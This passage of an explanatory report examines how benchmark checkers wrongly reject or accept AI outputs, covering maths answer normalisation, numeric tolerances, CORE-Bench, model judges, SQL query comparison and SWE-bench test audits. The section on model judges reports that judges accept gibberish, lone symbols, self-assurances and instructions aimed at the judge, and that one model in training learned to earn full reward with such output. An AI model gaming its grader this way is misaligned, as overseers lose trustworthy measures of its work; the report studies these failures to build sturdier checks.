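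They did find that 34.4% of the solutions that had passed five coding benchmarks violated some genuine requirement. This supports those who want more demanding checks, but it can't show that existing checks are fair, because their method assumes that none of a benchmark's own tests are overspecified.

Solvers can also fail by inferring *more* than the test's author did. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), models that received extra security requirements failed six tasks that they had passed without those requirements. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected "pass1", the password the test used to register a user.

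Another option is to let the solver ask for clarification. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) starts with vague requirements and provides a simulated user who answers questions. The paper also reports runs of the same tasks with fuller descriptions, which helps to separate a failure to discover what the user wanted from a failure to build it. The two skills don't always go together. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall.

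### A working rule

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Few people would defend failing an expert for choosing a different but equally good constant, or accept a git clone that can overwrite their other files. Stated and conventional requirements are fair to check, whether they concern output or structure. A detail that neither the task nor convention settles is fair to check only if the wrong choice would cause harm that the checker's author can name.

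This exception needs limits, since almost any design makes some imaginable change harder. The author should be able to say who would be harmed and in what ordinary situation. It also helps to ask whether a competent solver would still defend the choice after learning the consequence. A physiologist would still defend her constants, while hardly anyone would defend the git clone. Counting how many solvers meet the requirement without being told is a poor substitute for asking this, because most runs of a strong model missed the danger in the git clone.

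| Requirement | Basis | Fair to check? |
|---|---|---|
| The git clone leaves files outside the project alone | Consequence: a user can lose other work. Git itself also refuses to add such files | Yes |
| The whole warning goes through LOG_WARNING() | Stated, on the better reading | Yes |
| The warning is one chained statement | None | No |
| The leaf simulation uses one family's constants, and the task names no family | None | No |
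| The same constants, and the task names the family | Stated | Yes |
| The program accepts the password "pass1" | None | No |

Even a fair structural check should have its own score. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports the share of solutions that work, the share that are secure and the share that are both, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Separate figures also reveal trade-offs that the combined figure can hide. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports that when Claude Code was asked for security as well as function, the secure share rose from 87.1% to 91.2% and the working share fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both barely changed, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

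The simplest way to keep the scores apart is to store a verdict for every criterion and decide later how much each one counts. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the grader isn't given the severity of each criterion. The benchmark applies those weights afterwards, so anyone who thinks a split warning should lower the score by a few points instead of reducing it to zero can recalculate the results without regrading the work.

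## Comparing answers, numbers and database queries

Many tasks ask for a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a table of database results. The checker compares the answer with a key and often rejects correct answers because their notation differs from the key's. A probability question rarely specifies whether to write 1/2 or 0.5, so the checker has to accept both.

### Extract, normalise, compare

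Suppose the answer key is 1/2 and a model ends its response with "The probability is `\boxed{0.5}`." `\boxed` is a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, that draws a box around its contents, and many prompts ask the model to put its final answer in one. A typical checker then works in three steps.

1. It extracts the final answer from the response. Here it finds the box and keeps 0.5. Other checkers look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number.
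2. It normalises the answer and the key, which means rewriting both in a canonical form, one agreed way of writing every equivalent version. For example, it may delete spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop.
3. It compares the results. The simplest method compares them as strings, character by character. A numeric comparison calculates both values and checks whether they are close enough. A symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra program such as SymPy to check whether their difference simplifies to zero.

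A correct answer can fail at any of these steps:

| Key | Correct answer | Step that can fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | `\boxed{1/2}` | Extraction | The checker expects a bare answer and treats the box as part of it |
| 1/2 | `1/2.` | Normalisation | The checker does not delete the full stop |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Comparison | The strings differ, although the numbers are equal |
| x² + x | x(x + 1) | Comparison | The strings differ, and only a symbolic comparison shows that the formulas are equal |
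| π/4 | 45° | Comparison | The checker does not convert degrees to radians |

The angle example comes from Huang and colleagues. Another rejected answer gave the formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, where the key had the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from n. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the method of extracting answers can alone shift scores on MATH, a popular set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

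Making each step more lenient risks accepting wrong answers. A checker that deletes units accepts 5 metres when the correct answer is 5 kilometres. A symbolic comparison accepts x² − 1 as the answer to "Factorise x² − 1" because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1), even though the task is to write the expression in factorised form.

### An audit of four answer checkers

Measuring false rejections usually requires judging many answers by hand. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting answer keys in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. If a checker rejects a rewritten key, it has made a false rejection. Changes that alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, reveal false acceptances in the same way.

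The audit applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations. Two used Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, with one set to look for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison and finally SymPy.

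| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got any verdict | Failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of notation it claims to handle, so these percentages come from overlapping sets of 22,953 to 31,266 answers. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers that both received, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom mention.

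The most common causes are simple differences in formatting. Math-Verify in its LaTeX setting accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction when a full stop or line break followed it. Fixing only the whitespace and punctuation failures would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to almost 99%. The string normaliser also rejected 25.4% of the answers that replaced a fraction with a decimal or a decimal with a fraction.

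However, the 93.0% figure partly reflects how Xin built the test. Changes to whitespace and punctuation made up half of the answers for that configuration. The configuration rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%, against 37.2%), but there were only 634 of them. Real responses contain a different mixture. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted between 88% and 95% of a strong model's correct responses, depending on the dataset.

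The results also depend on 2,000 synthetic keys, which Xin added because sets and intervals are rare in the real datasets. Without them, the gap between the best and worst configurations shrinks from 41 to 31 points, and the cascade slightly outperforms the string normaliser.

Xin counted crashes separately from rejections. Whenever the cascade failed to accept an equivalent answer, it had crashed, and it crashed on all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 for 1/2. The programmer therefore needs to repair the part that reads the answers, because loosening the comparison would not help. Recording crashes as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer of some kind, its false acceptance rate for that kind appears to be zero, even though it never evaluated any of them.

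The string normaliser accepted no boxed answers, and Math-Verify accepted 8.0% or 75.1% of them, depending on the setting. Xin did not count these rejections as errors, because another program may handle extraction. But anyone who builds a grader from such parts has to make sure that one of them removes the box.

### How close is close enough?

Numeric comparisons need a tolerance, since 0.333 and 1/3 are not exactly equal. A relative tolerance allows an error in proportion to the key. An answer a passes against a key k if

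|a − k| ≤ r × |k|.

The cascade in Xin's audit uses r = 0.0001. For a key of 5,000, the largest allowed error is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. For a key of 10,000, the limit is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected those with keys below 10,000 and accepted the rest, while the other three configurations rejected all 1,287.

If the question was how many ways there are to arrange some objects, 10,001 is simply wrong. Whole numbers that count something need an exact comparison. Measurements and approximations need a tolerance based on the task, such as the number of decimal places that it asks for. A relative tolerance also allows no error at all when the key is zero, so programmers often combine it with a small absolute one:

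|a − k| ≤ max(r × |k|, c).

The right allowance c depends on the size of the expected answer. A value of 0.01 is strict for a distance in kilometres between two cities but very generous for a probability of 0.003.

#### The CORE-Bench intervals

Benchmark designers can set a tolerance by estimating how much correct answers vary, instead of choosing it by hand. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks agents to rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Some of that code uses random numbers, so two correct runs can produce different answers. The benchmark's designers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time.

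For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The value of t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and for three runs it is 4.303. The square root is √(4/3), or 1.155, so the interval is m ± 4.97s. If the three runs give 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818, the mean is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the checker accepts values from about 0.800 to 0.830.

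But if all three runs give 0.8153, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Another computer may add the same numbers in a different order and get 0.8153000000000001, which is outside the interval. Single-point intervals were common, because only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. An agent also had to answer every question about a paper correctly to pass the task, so one rounding difference could make it fail the whole task.

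The formula can be too lenient as well. If the three runs give accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the interval extends from 0.30 to 1.30, and almost any answer passes. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. A better rule for CORE-Bench would combine the interval with a minimum width, to allow for rounding, and a maximum width based on how precise the answer must be.

The errors became visible when an agent came close to solving the benchmark. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had risen from 42% to 95% on the hardest level. This rise has two separate causes:

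- From 42% to 78%, the grading stayed the same and the agent software changed. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the benchmark's own CORE-Agent.
- From 78% to 95%, the agent's work stayed the same and the grading changed. The benchmark's team reviewed the failures by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that nobody could reproduce any more, because a dataset had disappeared from the web.

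Zero-width intervals were the problem in only some of the regraded tasks. In others, the instructions had several valid readings, or the agent had used a correct method that the team had not expected. The team did not break the tasks down by cause in that announcement.

Claude Code did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% with it and 51% with CORE-Agent. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also lists the corrected score beside automatic scores for all the other agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, for example, has 62%. Nobody regraded that agent's failures, so the fair comparison is with the stronger agent's automatic score of 78%.

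The team later studied the agents' logs more systematically in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answer keys and impossible tasks, and shortcuts in 20 that let an agent get an answer without reproducing the paper. On the corrected version of the benchmark, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Of 56 remaining failures that the researchers traced to a cause, only two involved precision or rounding, and one involved the answer's format. The errors were much harder to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that the checker could reject.

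### Rules and model judges

Nobody can write a rule for every notation, so another approach is to give a language model the answer key and the submitted answer and ask whether they mean the same thing. A model can work out that 45° is π/4 or that 180 minutes is three hours without a separate rule for each conversion.

Rule-based checkers perform worst where answers vary most. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, accepted 92% of correct answers to MATH problems but only 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. On general science questions, the three rule-based checkers accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers. In all the tests, at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

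In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited about 226,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model that Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker, had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. Two larger language models reviewed each response, and the researchers counted a rejection as wrong only if both models judged the answer correct. The researchers then checked 200 of these cases by hand and agreed with 199. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The audit included only responses with a boxed answer, so it leaves out correct work that was rejected because the box was missing.

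#### Asking the judge only after a rejection

Since rules rarely accept wrong answers, there is little reason to review the answers they accept. Both research groups therefore used a hybrid: the rules go first, and a model judges only what they reject. If the rules accept a share p of correct answers, and the model accepts a share q of the correct ones that remain, the hybrid accepts

p + (1 − p) × q.

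On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify accepted 87.7% of the correct answers. The best judge in the study by Huang and colleagues, a small model trained for this purpose, accepted 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejected. For the hybrid, the formula gives 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84, or about 98%, and the measured figure was 97.6%. Precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. The hybrid can also beat the judge on its own, because small judges sometimes overthink easy cases. One 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of the correct Skywork-OR1 answers alone and 90% together with Math-Verify.

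TinyV is a judge of the same size, which Xu and colleagues trained on 159,000 examples to answer only "True" or "False". They used it in training runs, where rejecting correct answers deprives a model of useful feedback. It added only 6% overhead. One model averaged 54.5% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with TinyV, compared with 51.8% when trained with the rules alone. Another averaged 60.0% with TinyV and 57.2% with the rules alone.

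Most of that gain came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which the researchers had assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check. The two models improved by 10 and 6 points on that benchmark. On the other three, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. The training questions had also all produced false rejections, so a developer with ordinary questions should expect a smaller gain.

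#### What model judges wrongly accept

Language model judges can accept too many wrong answers even when those answers are ordinary. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A different model erred in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

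A bigger concern is that many judges also accept text that isn't an answer at all. Huang and colleagues found several kinds:

- a single symbol, such as an opening brace;
- long strings of gibberish;
- assurances such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct";
- instructions addressed to the judge;
- formatting code for web pages.

One small mathematics model accepted 44.4% of the single symbols and similar empty answers. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones were usually, but not always, harder to fool. A mathematics model with 72 billion parameters accepted 18.9% of the empty answers, while a general model of the same size accepted 0.4%. But in another study cited by Gupta and Joshi, that general model accepted an average of 66.8% of such tricks, including stock openings such as "Thought Process:". A low rate on one set of tricks is therefore weak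 evidence that a model is hard to fool in general.

Asking the judge only after the rules reject an answer gives no protection here, because the rules reject gibberish and so send all of it to the judge. In one training run, the model learned after about 450 steps that an opening brace or a long string of nonsense earned the full reward. Judges that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning were much more robust. The two that Huang and colleagues tested accepted each kind of trick at most 1.1% of the time in their main comparison. It also makes sense to reject answers of the wrong kind before they reach the judge, such as an answer with no digits, number words or mathematical symbols when the question asks for a number.

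### Checking database queries

A database returns information in response to queries, which people usually write in a language called SQL. In a text-to-SQL task, a model receives a question in English and has to write the query that answers it. The benchmark supplies a reference query, but many other queries can be correct. These two both find the latest date in a table of student transcripts:

```sql
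SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts
ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1;

SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts;
```

The query with ORDER BY sorts the dates from latest to earliest and keeps the first one. The query with MAX computes the latest date without sorting. The two queries return the same result whenever the table has at least one row.

**Matching the text** rejects either query if the other is the reference. **Matching the parts** splits each query into clauses and compares them regardless of order. It does the same here because only one query has an ORDER BY clause. Spider, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark, used this method as its official measure. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) found in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* that it wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average across 21 systems, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

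**Running both queries on one database** and comparing the results solves this problem but lets some wrong queries pass by luck. Suppose the question asks for everyone aged 34 or over:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34;   -- reference
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age > 34;    -- wrong
```

If the people in the database are 22, 35 and 51, both queries return the same two names. The mistake shows only when the table includes someone who is exactly 34. Across the same 21 systems, running the queries on Spider's original databases wrongly accepted 6.5% of the queries on average, and 11.0% for the hardest questions.

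**Running them on several chosen databases** makes such luck much less likely. The method of Zhong and colleagues has four steps.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the reference query. Change >= to >, for example, or 34 to 35, or delete a condition. There were 94 copies per query on average.
2. Fill up to 1,000 databases with random data, and include values from the query and others close to them, such as 34 and 35.
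3. Keep a database only if it reveals a difference between the reference and an altered copy that none of the databases kept so far could reveal.
4. Accept a model's query if it returns the same results as the reference on every database that remains. On average there were 42.

The 1,000 databases exposed more than 99% of the altered copies, and most of the rest were equivalent to the reference. Spider's original databases had missed 5%. Running all the reference queries took 75 minutes on a single processor, up from 1.2 minutes, which is still practical. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that their method had accepted and clause matching had rejected, and all 100 were correct.

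In principle, this method never rejects a query that is equivalent to the reference, since equivalent queries agree on every database. But random data can describe impossible situations, where a correct query may disagree with the reference. Zhong and colleagues imagine a table of basketball games with both teams' scores and a column recording whether team A won. A query can find team A's wins using either the scores or the column, but the results will differ if a random database contains a game that team A won with fewer points. The two transcript queries also differ on an empty table, where the one with ORDER BY returns no rows and the one with MAX returns a row containing an empty value. The random data should therefore exclude cases that the real database could never contain.

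#### Proving that two queries are equivalent

Random data can miss a rare difference between two queries, so *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for one systematically. It translates both queries into logical constraints and adds the condition that their results differ. A program called a solver then looks for a database that meets all the constraints. If it finds one, that database is a counterexample showing that the queries are not equivalent.

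No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always return the same results, so the solver searches only databases up to a chosen size for one where the results differ. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) allows two rows per table and 30 seconds per check. If every order is a row in one table, two rows are too few to distinguish "customers with more than two orders" from "customers with more than three", because both queries always return nothing. The search may also end without a verdict. The paper's system therefore compares the results on an ordinary database first and uses the solver only to catch queries that may have matched by luck.

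### When two tables of results count as the same

After running the two queries, the checker still has to compare two tables, which can differ in details the question didn't specify. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a column called TotalOrders in one result and something else in the other. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) adds row order, the treatment of missing values and decimal precision.

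Column order also causes some false rejections. In *AskWise* (2026), 453 queries from two models ran successfully but matched neither of two reference results. Rearranging the columns made 32 of them match. In one case, the query returned the opening year and then the staff size, as the question asked, but the reference had the staff size first.

A comparison that ignores too much can accept wrong answers. BIRD, another popular benchmark, compares results as sets of rows, according to Klopfenstein and colleagues. This ignores row order, even when the question asks for a ranking, and duplicates, which matter if each row is a separate sale.

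Researchers disagree about whether an extra column makes a query result wrong. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) ignores column names but counts an extra column as an error, because a program that reads the second column could get the wrong business figure. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) counts such a result as valid, because an experienced user can delete the column with one short command, though it recommends a penalty for the extra computing. The better rule depends on who or what will use the result. If another program will use it, the task should state the exact columns and the checker should enforce them. If a person asked who the oldest employee is, a table that also gives the employee's age is a good answer.

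Once the task states the format, the solver has to follow it. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks in computational biology, Claude Opus 5 replaced column names specified in the instructions, and the checker treated those columns as missing. Format violations on three tasks were the main reason it finished seventh. Without those tasks, it would have been second, with a score of 0.455 against the leader's 0.458. These rejections were fair, since most other models used the right format. Separate scores for format and content would have been more useful, though.

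Some benchmarks enforce a format that they never state. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider, where a query passed only if it removed quotation marks from the data. The questions didn't mention this requirement, so an otherwise correct query that left the marks in would fail.

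### When the reference query is wrong

Unstated formats are a small part of the errors Jin and colleagues found. An AI agent looked for possible errors, and human experts then judged that 263 of 498 examples in a part of BIRD (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%) had errors. The maintainers of Spider 2.0-Snow have since updated its reference queries, so the 62.8% figure describes an earlier version.

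Most of these errors are wrong answer keys, not overspecified checks. Several reference queries counted students from kindergarten upwards when the question asked about grades 1 to 12. Others left out Formula 1 drivers who had finished a race one or more laps behind the winner. In 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples, the question had more than one reasonable reading or did not make clear what the output should contain.

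The researchers measured the effect on scores by testing 16 systems on 100 BIRD examples, before and after correcting the 48 that had errors. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Scores fell for four systems, some of which had made the same mistakes as the reference queries. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32), although 100 questions are too few to separate systems with similar scores.

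For six examples, the researchers also changed the database so that wrong queries would stop passing. In one example, the query had to find the slowest lap in a race, and the database stored lap times as text. In alphabetical order, "11:00" comes before "1:35", so a query that sorts the times as text can miss an eleven-minute lap. The original data contained no such lap, so the mistake had no effect until the researchers added one.

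Wrong reference queries also complicate the case for stricter comparisons. When Klopfenstein and colleagues replaced BIRD's usual check with their solver, the accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. They examined the disagreements and found that the reference query was often the wrong one, so not all of the newly rejected queries had been passing by luck.

One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contained the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its author wanted to exclude both values, but the database ignores the second part, so patients with the result "+-" are still included. The models' query excluded both. On the test database, the two queries returned the same date of birth, so the correct query passed. The stricter comparison detects the difference between the queries and rejects the correct one.

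In another case, the question was how many male patients had undergone testing and received a particular diagnosis. The reference query counted examinations, while the model's query counted patients. Both returned 2 on the test database, and both interpretations of the question are defensible. A stricter comparison therefore improves grading only after someone has checked the reference queries and rewritten the ambiguous questions. Until then, its counterexamples are more useful for finding faults in the benchmark than for grading models.

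### Choosing a comparison

These methods can be combined. For example, the evaluation in *From Benchmarks to Production* matches columns, ignores row order, puts queries in canonical form and uses a model judge. A designer can start with the cheapest method that suits the answer and review a sample of its rejections before adding another.

| Method | Suitable for | Correct work it may reject | Wrong work it may accept |
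|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | Short answers with few possible notations, such as names, sets and whole numbers | Notation that the rules don't cover | Answers that differ only in something the rules delete, such as a unit |
| Tolerance | Measurements, approximations and results that vary between runs | Rounding differences, if the tolerance is zero or very small | Counts that are off by one, if the tolerance grows with the key |
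| Execution | Database queries, preferably on several chosen databases | Results with a different but acceptable layout, or any correct query if the reference is wrong | Queries that match the reference by luck |
| Equivalence proof | Formulas and queries with a carefully checked reference | Queries that differ from the reference only on impossible data | Queries that differ only on databases larger than the limit, or a formula in the wrong form |
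| Model judge | Answers in ordinary language, and answers that the rules have rejected | Unusual but valid answers | Plausible wrong answers, single symbols, gibberish and instructions to the judge |

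## Testing programs without fixing how they are written

A checker can compare two numbers or two tables of results directly. Comparing the text of two programs is a poor way to check whether they do the same job, because programs that do may have few lines in common. Graders therefore run the program and test what it does. But a test has to call something by a particular name, pass arguments in a particular order and check for a result in a particular form, and the task may have left any of these choices to the programmer.

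### How a bug report becomes a benchmark task

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. A developer who wants to change a project submits a *pull request*, and the maintainers *merge* it if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned pull requests into tasks in four steps.

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
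2. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files.
3. They split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the tests, and the remaining changes became the reference solution.
4. They ran the tests on the old code with and without the reference solution, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

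This left 2,294 tasks. A typical task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests. The solver never sees the pull request discussion, where developers often settle names and wording.

The fourth step shows that the tests distinguish the old code from the reference solution. It doesn't show whether they accept other correct solutions, because nobody ran any. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same weakness in tasks that people write from scratch. Task writers often base the tests on their own solution, and may end up checking that the Pandas library is installed when the task doesn't require it.

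Tests with this origin can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). Anyone who loosens a test therefore has to make sure it still catches wrong programs.

Jimenez and colleagues foresaw the problem with names. They meant to exclude every task whose tests call a function or class that the reference solution introduced, since such names are usually arbitrary and even a human developer might be unable to guess them. Their filter searched the test log from before the fix for ImportError and AttributeError, which Python reports when code refers to a name that doesn't exist, but at least one such task got through. *SWE-Factory* (2025) later called such tasks "error2pass", because their tests can't run without the fix, and found that including them can make models look less capable than they are.

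### A missing function name and two missing bug reports

That task is pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have. The report gives this example:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
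        self.a = a
```

The user would like to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who fixed this added a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The report never mentions `get_annotation`. A programmer could read the type hints inside an existing function, or write a new function with a different name. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail on this import. The line is at the top of the test file, so Python stops with an error before it runs any test in that file, including tests that have nothing to do with type hints. The result looks like a total failure even if the diagram is exactly what the user wanted.

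The other example from the same audit is the SymPy task sympy-18199, whose tests cover three problems although its description mentions only one. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave remainder 0. The original pull request also made the function work when p is not prime, which the description doesn't mention.

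These tests call an existing public function and don't depend on how the solver finds the roots, so making them more flexible would not help a solver who fixed only the missing root. In pylint-4551, the description already covers the feature being tested, and the fix is to test it through something every solution has in common.

### Two audits by OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded any task in which even one of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review, including pylint-4551. OpenAI has since audited both Verified and its intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro.

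| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (731 public tasks) |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter had flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, and a second team to confirm each problem | AI agents supervised by a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |
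| Judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% of the 731 according to the agents, 34.1% according to the engineers |

In the February audit, 35.5% of the 138 tasks had tests that were too narrow, like those of pylint-4551, and 18.8% had tests that were too wide, like those of sympy-18199. Another 5.1% had other problems.

The summary of OpenAI's article says that the tasks in the 59.4% total have "flawed test cases that reject functionally correct submissions", but the detailed section says that they have material issues in "test design and/or problem description". The second description is broader and fits the breakdown better, since the total includes the miscellaneous problems. The share of tasks with overspecified checks is 35.5%, or 49 tasks. None of these percentages applies to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked the ones that a strong model kept failing.

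#### Putting the missing names in the task

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro* by giving the solver more information. Where needed, they added to each description a list of requirements and an interface with the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. If a test looks for an exact log message, the requirements include that message.

To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues removed these additions and ran two models again. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different interfaces. But the removed requirements also describe behaviour that a solver could otherwise get wrong, which probably explains some of the drop. In one task, a program has to look up books in a second catalogue, but only if the request contains two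 particular settings. A solver who isn't told about that condition may write a program that behaves differently.

The July audit found that the additions had not solved the problem. The agents and the supervising researcher judged 200 of the 286 flagged tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its February advice to use it.

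These figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth. The two reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion. Besides false rejections, "broken" includes misleading descriptions and tests that are too weak, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. A broken task can still be possible to pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed some of the 200 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered a name.

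### Writing tests that accept any correct program

One response to bad tests is to discard the tasks that have them. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bugs without a bug report. A bug was kept only if three language models agreed that it met every criterion, including that its tests were not overly specific. This and other quality checks reduced 9,057 reproducible bugs to 4,068, and Lieret and colleagues accept that they may have lost meaningful ones. Better tests let a benchmark keep more of its tasks. The techniques below start with the simplest.

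#### Call the interface that the task names

The report in pylint-4551 names one thing that every solution must have, the `pyreverse` program itself. A test can save the user's example in a file, run the program on it and read the diagram:

```python
subprocess.run(["pyreverse", "-o", "dot", "-p", "demo", "example.py"],
               check=True)
diagram = Path("classes_demo.dot").read_text()
assert re.search(r"\ba : .*\b(str|string)\b", diagram, re.IGNORECASE)
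```

The last line checks for the attribute `a` followed by its type. It accepts `a : String`, as in the report, but also `a : str`, which uses Python's name for the type, and `a : Optional[str]`, which shows that the value may be missing. The test depends on the name of the output file and the way pyreverse writes a diagram, but the existing program already determines both.

Tests like this are slower than tests of a single function, and a failure shows less about what went wrong. That matters much less in a benchmark, where the main goal is a correct verdict, than it does to a developer who has to find the bug.

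#### Check the kind of error, not its wording

OpenAI's main example of an overly specific test in 2024 came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The developers decided to deprecate the argument, which means warning people that a later version will remove it. The test requires the exact text of that warning, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the solver can't see. In simplified form:

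```python
# Requires the exact message
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=full_message):
    vectorizer.transform(documents, copy=True)

# Accepts any message
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning):
    vectorizer.transform(documents, copy=True)
```

The second version is better but still unfairly rejects some solutions. The user never asked for a deprecation, and a programmer could reasonably make the argument work instead. Even the looser test would be fair only if the description required deprecating the argument.

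If the task says that an error message must identify the file that caused the error, the test can check only that the message contains the file's name, so the programmer can word the rest freely.

#### Compare unordered results as sets

`nthroot_mod` can return all the roots of an equation as a list. The square roots of 4 for p = 17 are 2 and 15, since 15² = 225 = 13 × 17 + 4. Nothing in the mathematics puts one before the other, so the test can compare sets:

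```python
roots = nthroot_mod(4, 2, 17, all_roots=True)
assert set(roots) == {2, 15}
```

This accepts [2, 15] and [15, 2]. If repeated items should fail, `Counter(roots) == Counter([2, 15])` ignores order but still compares how often each item occurs.

#### Test properties that every correct program has

The tests so far check one example each. In *property-based testing*, the author instead writes down a condition that must hold for every input, and a library generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. This test uses Hypothesis, a Python library for the purpose:

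```python
@given(a=st.integers(0, 500), n=st.integers(2, 6),
       p=st.sampled_from([3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17]))
def test_roots(a, n, p):
    roots = nthroot_mod(a, n, p, all_roots=True) or []
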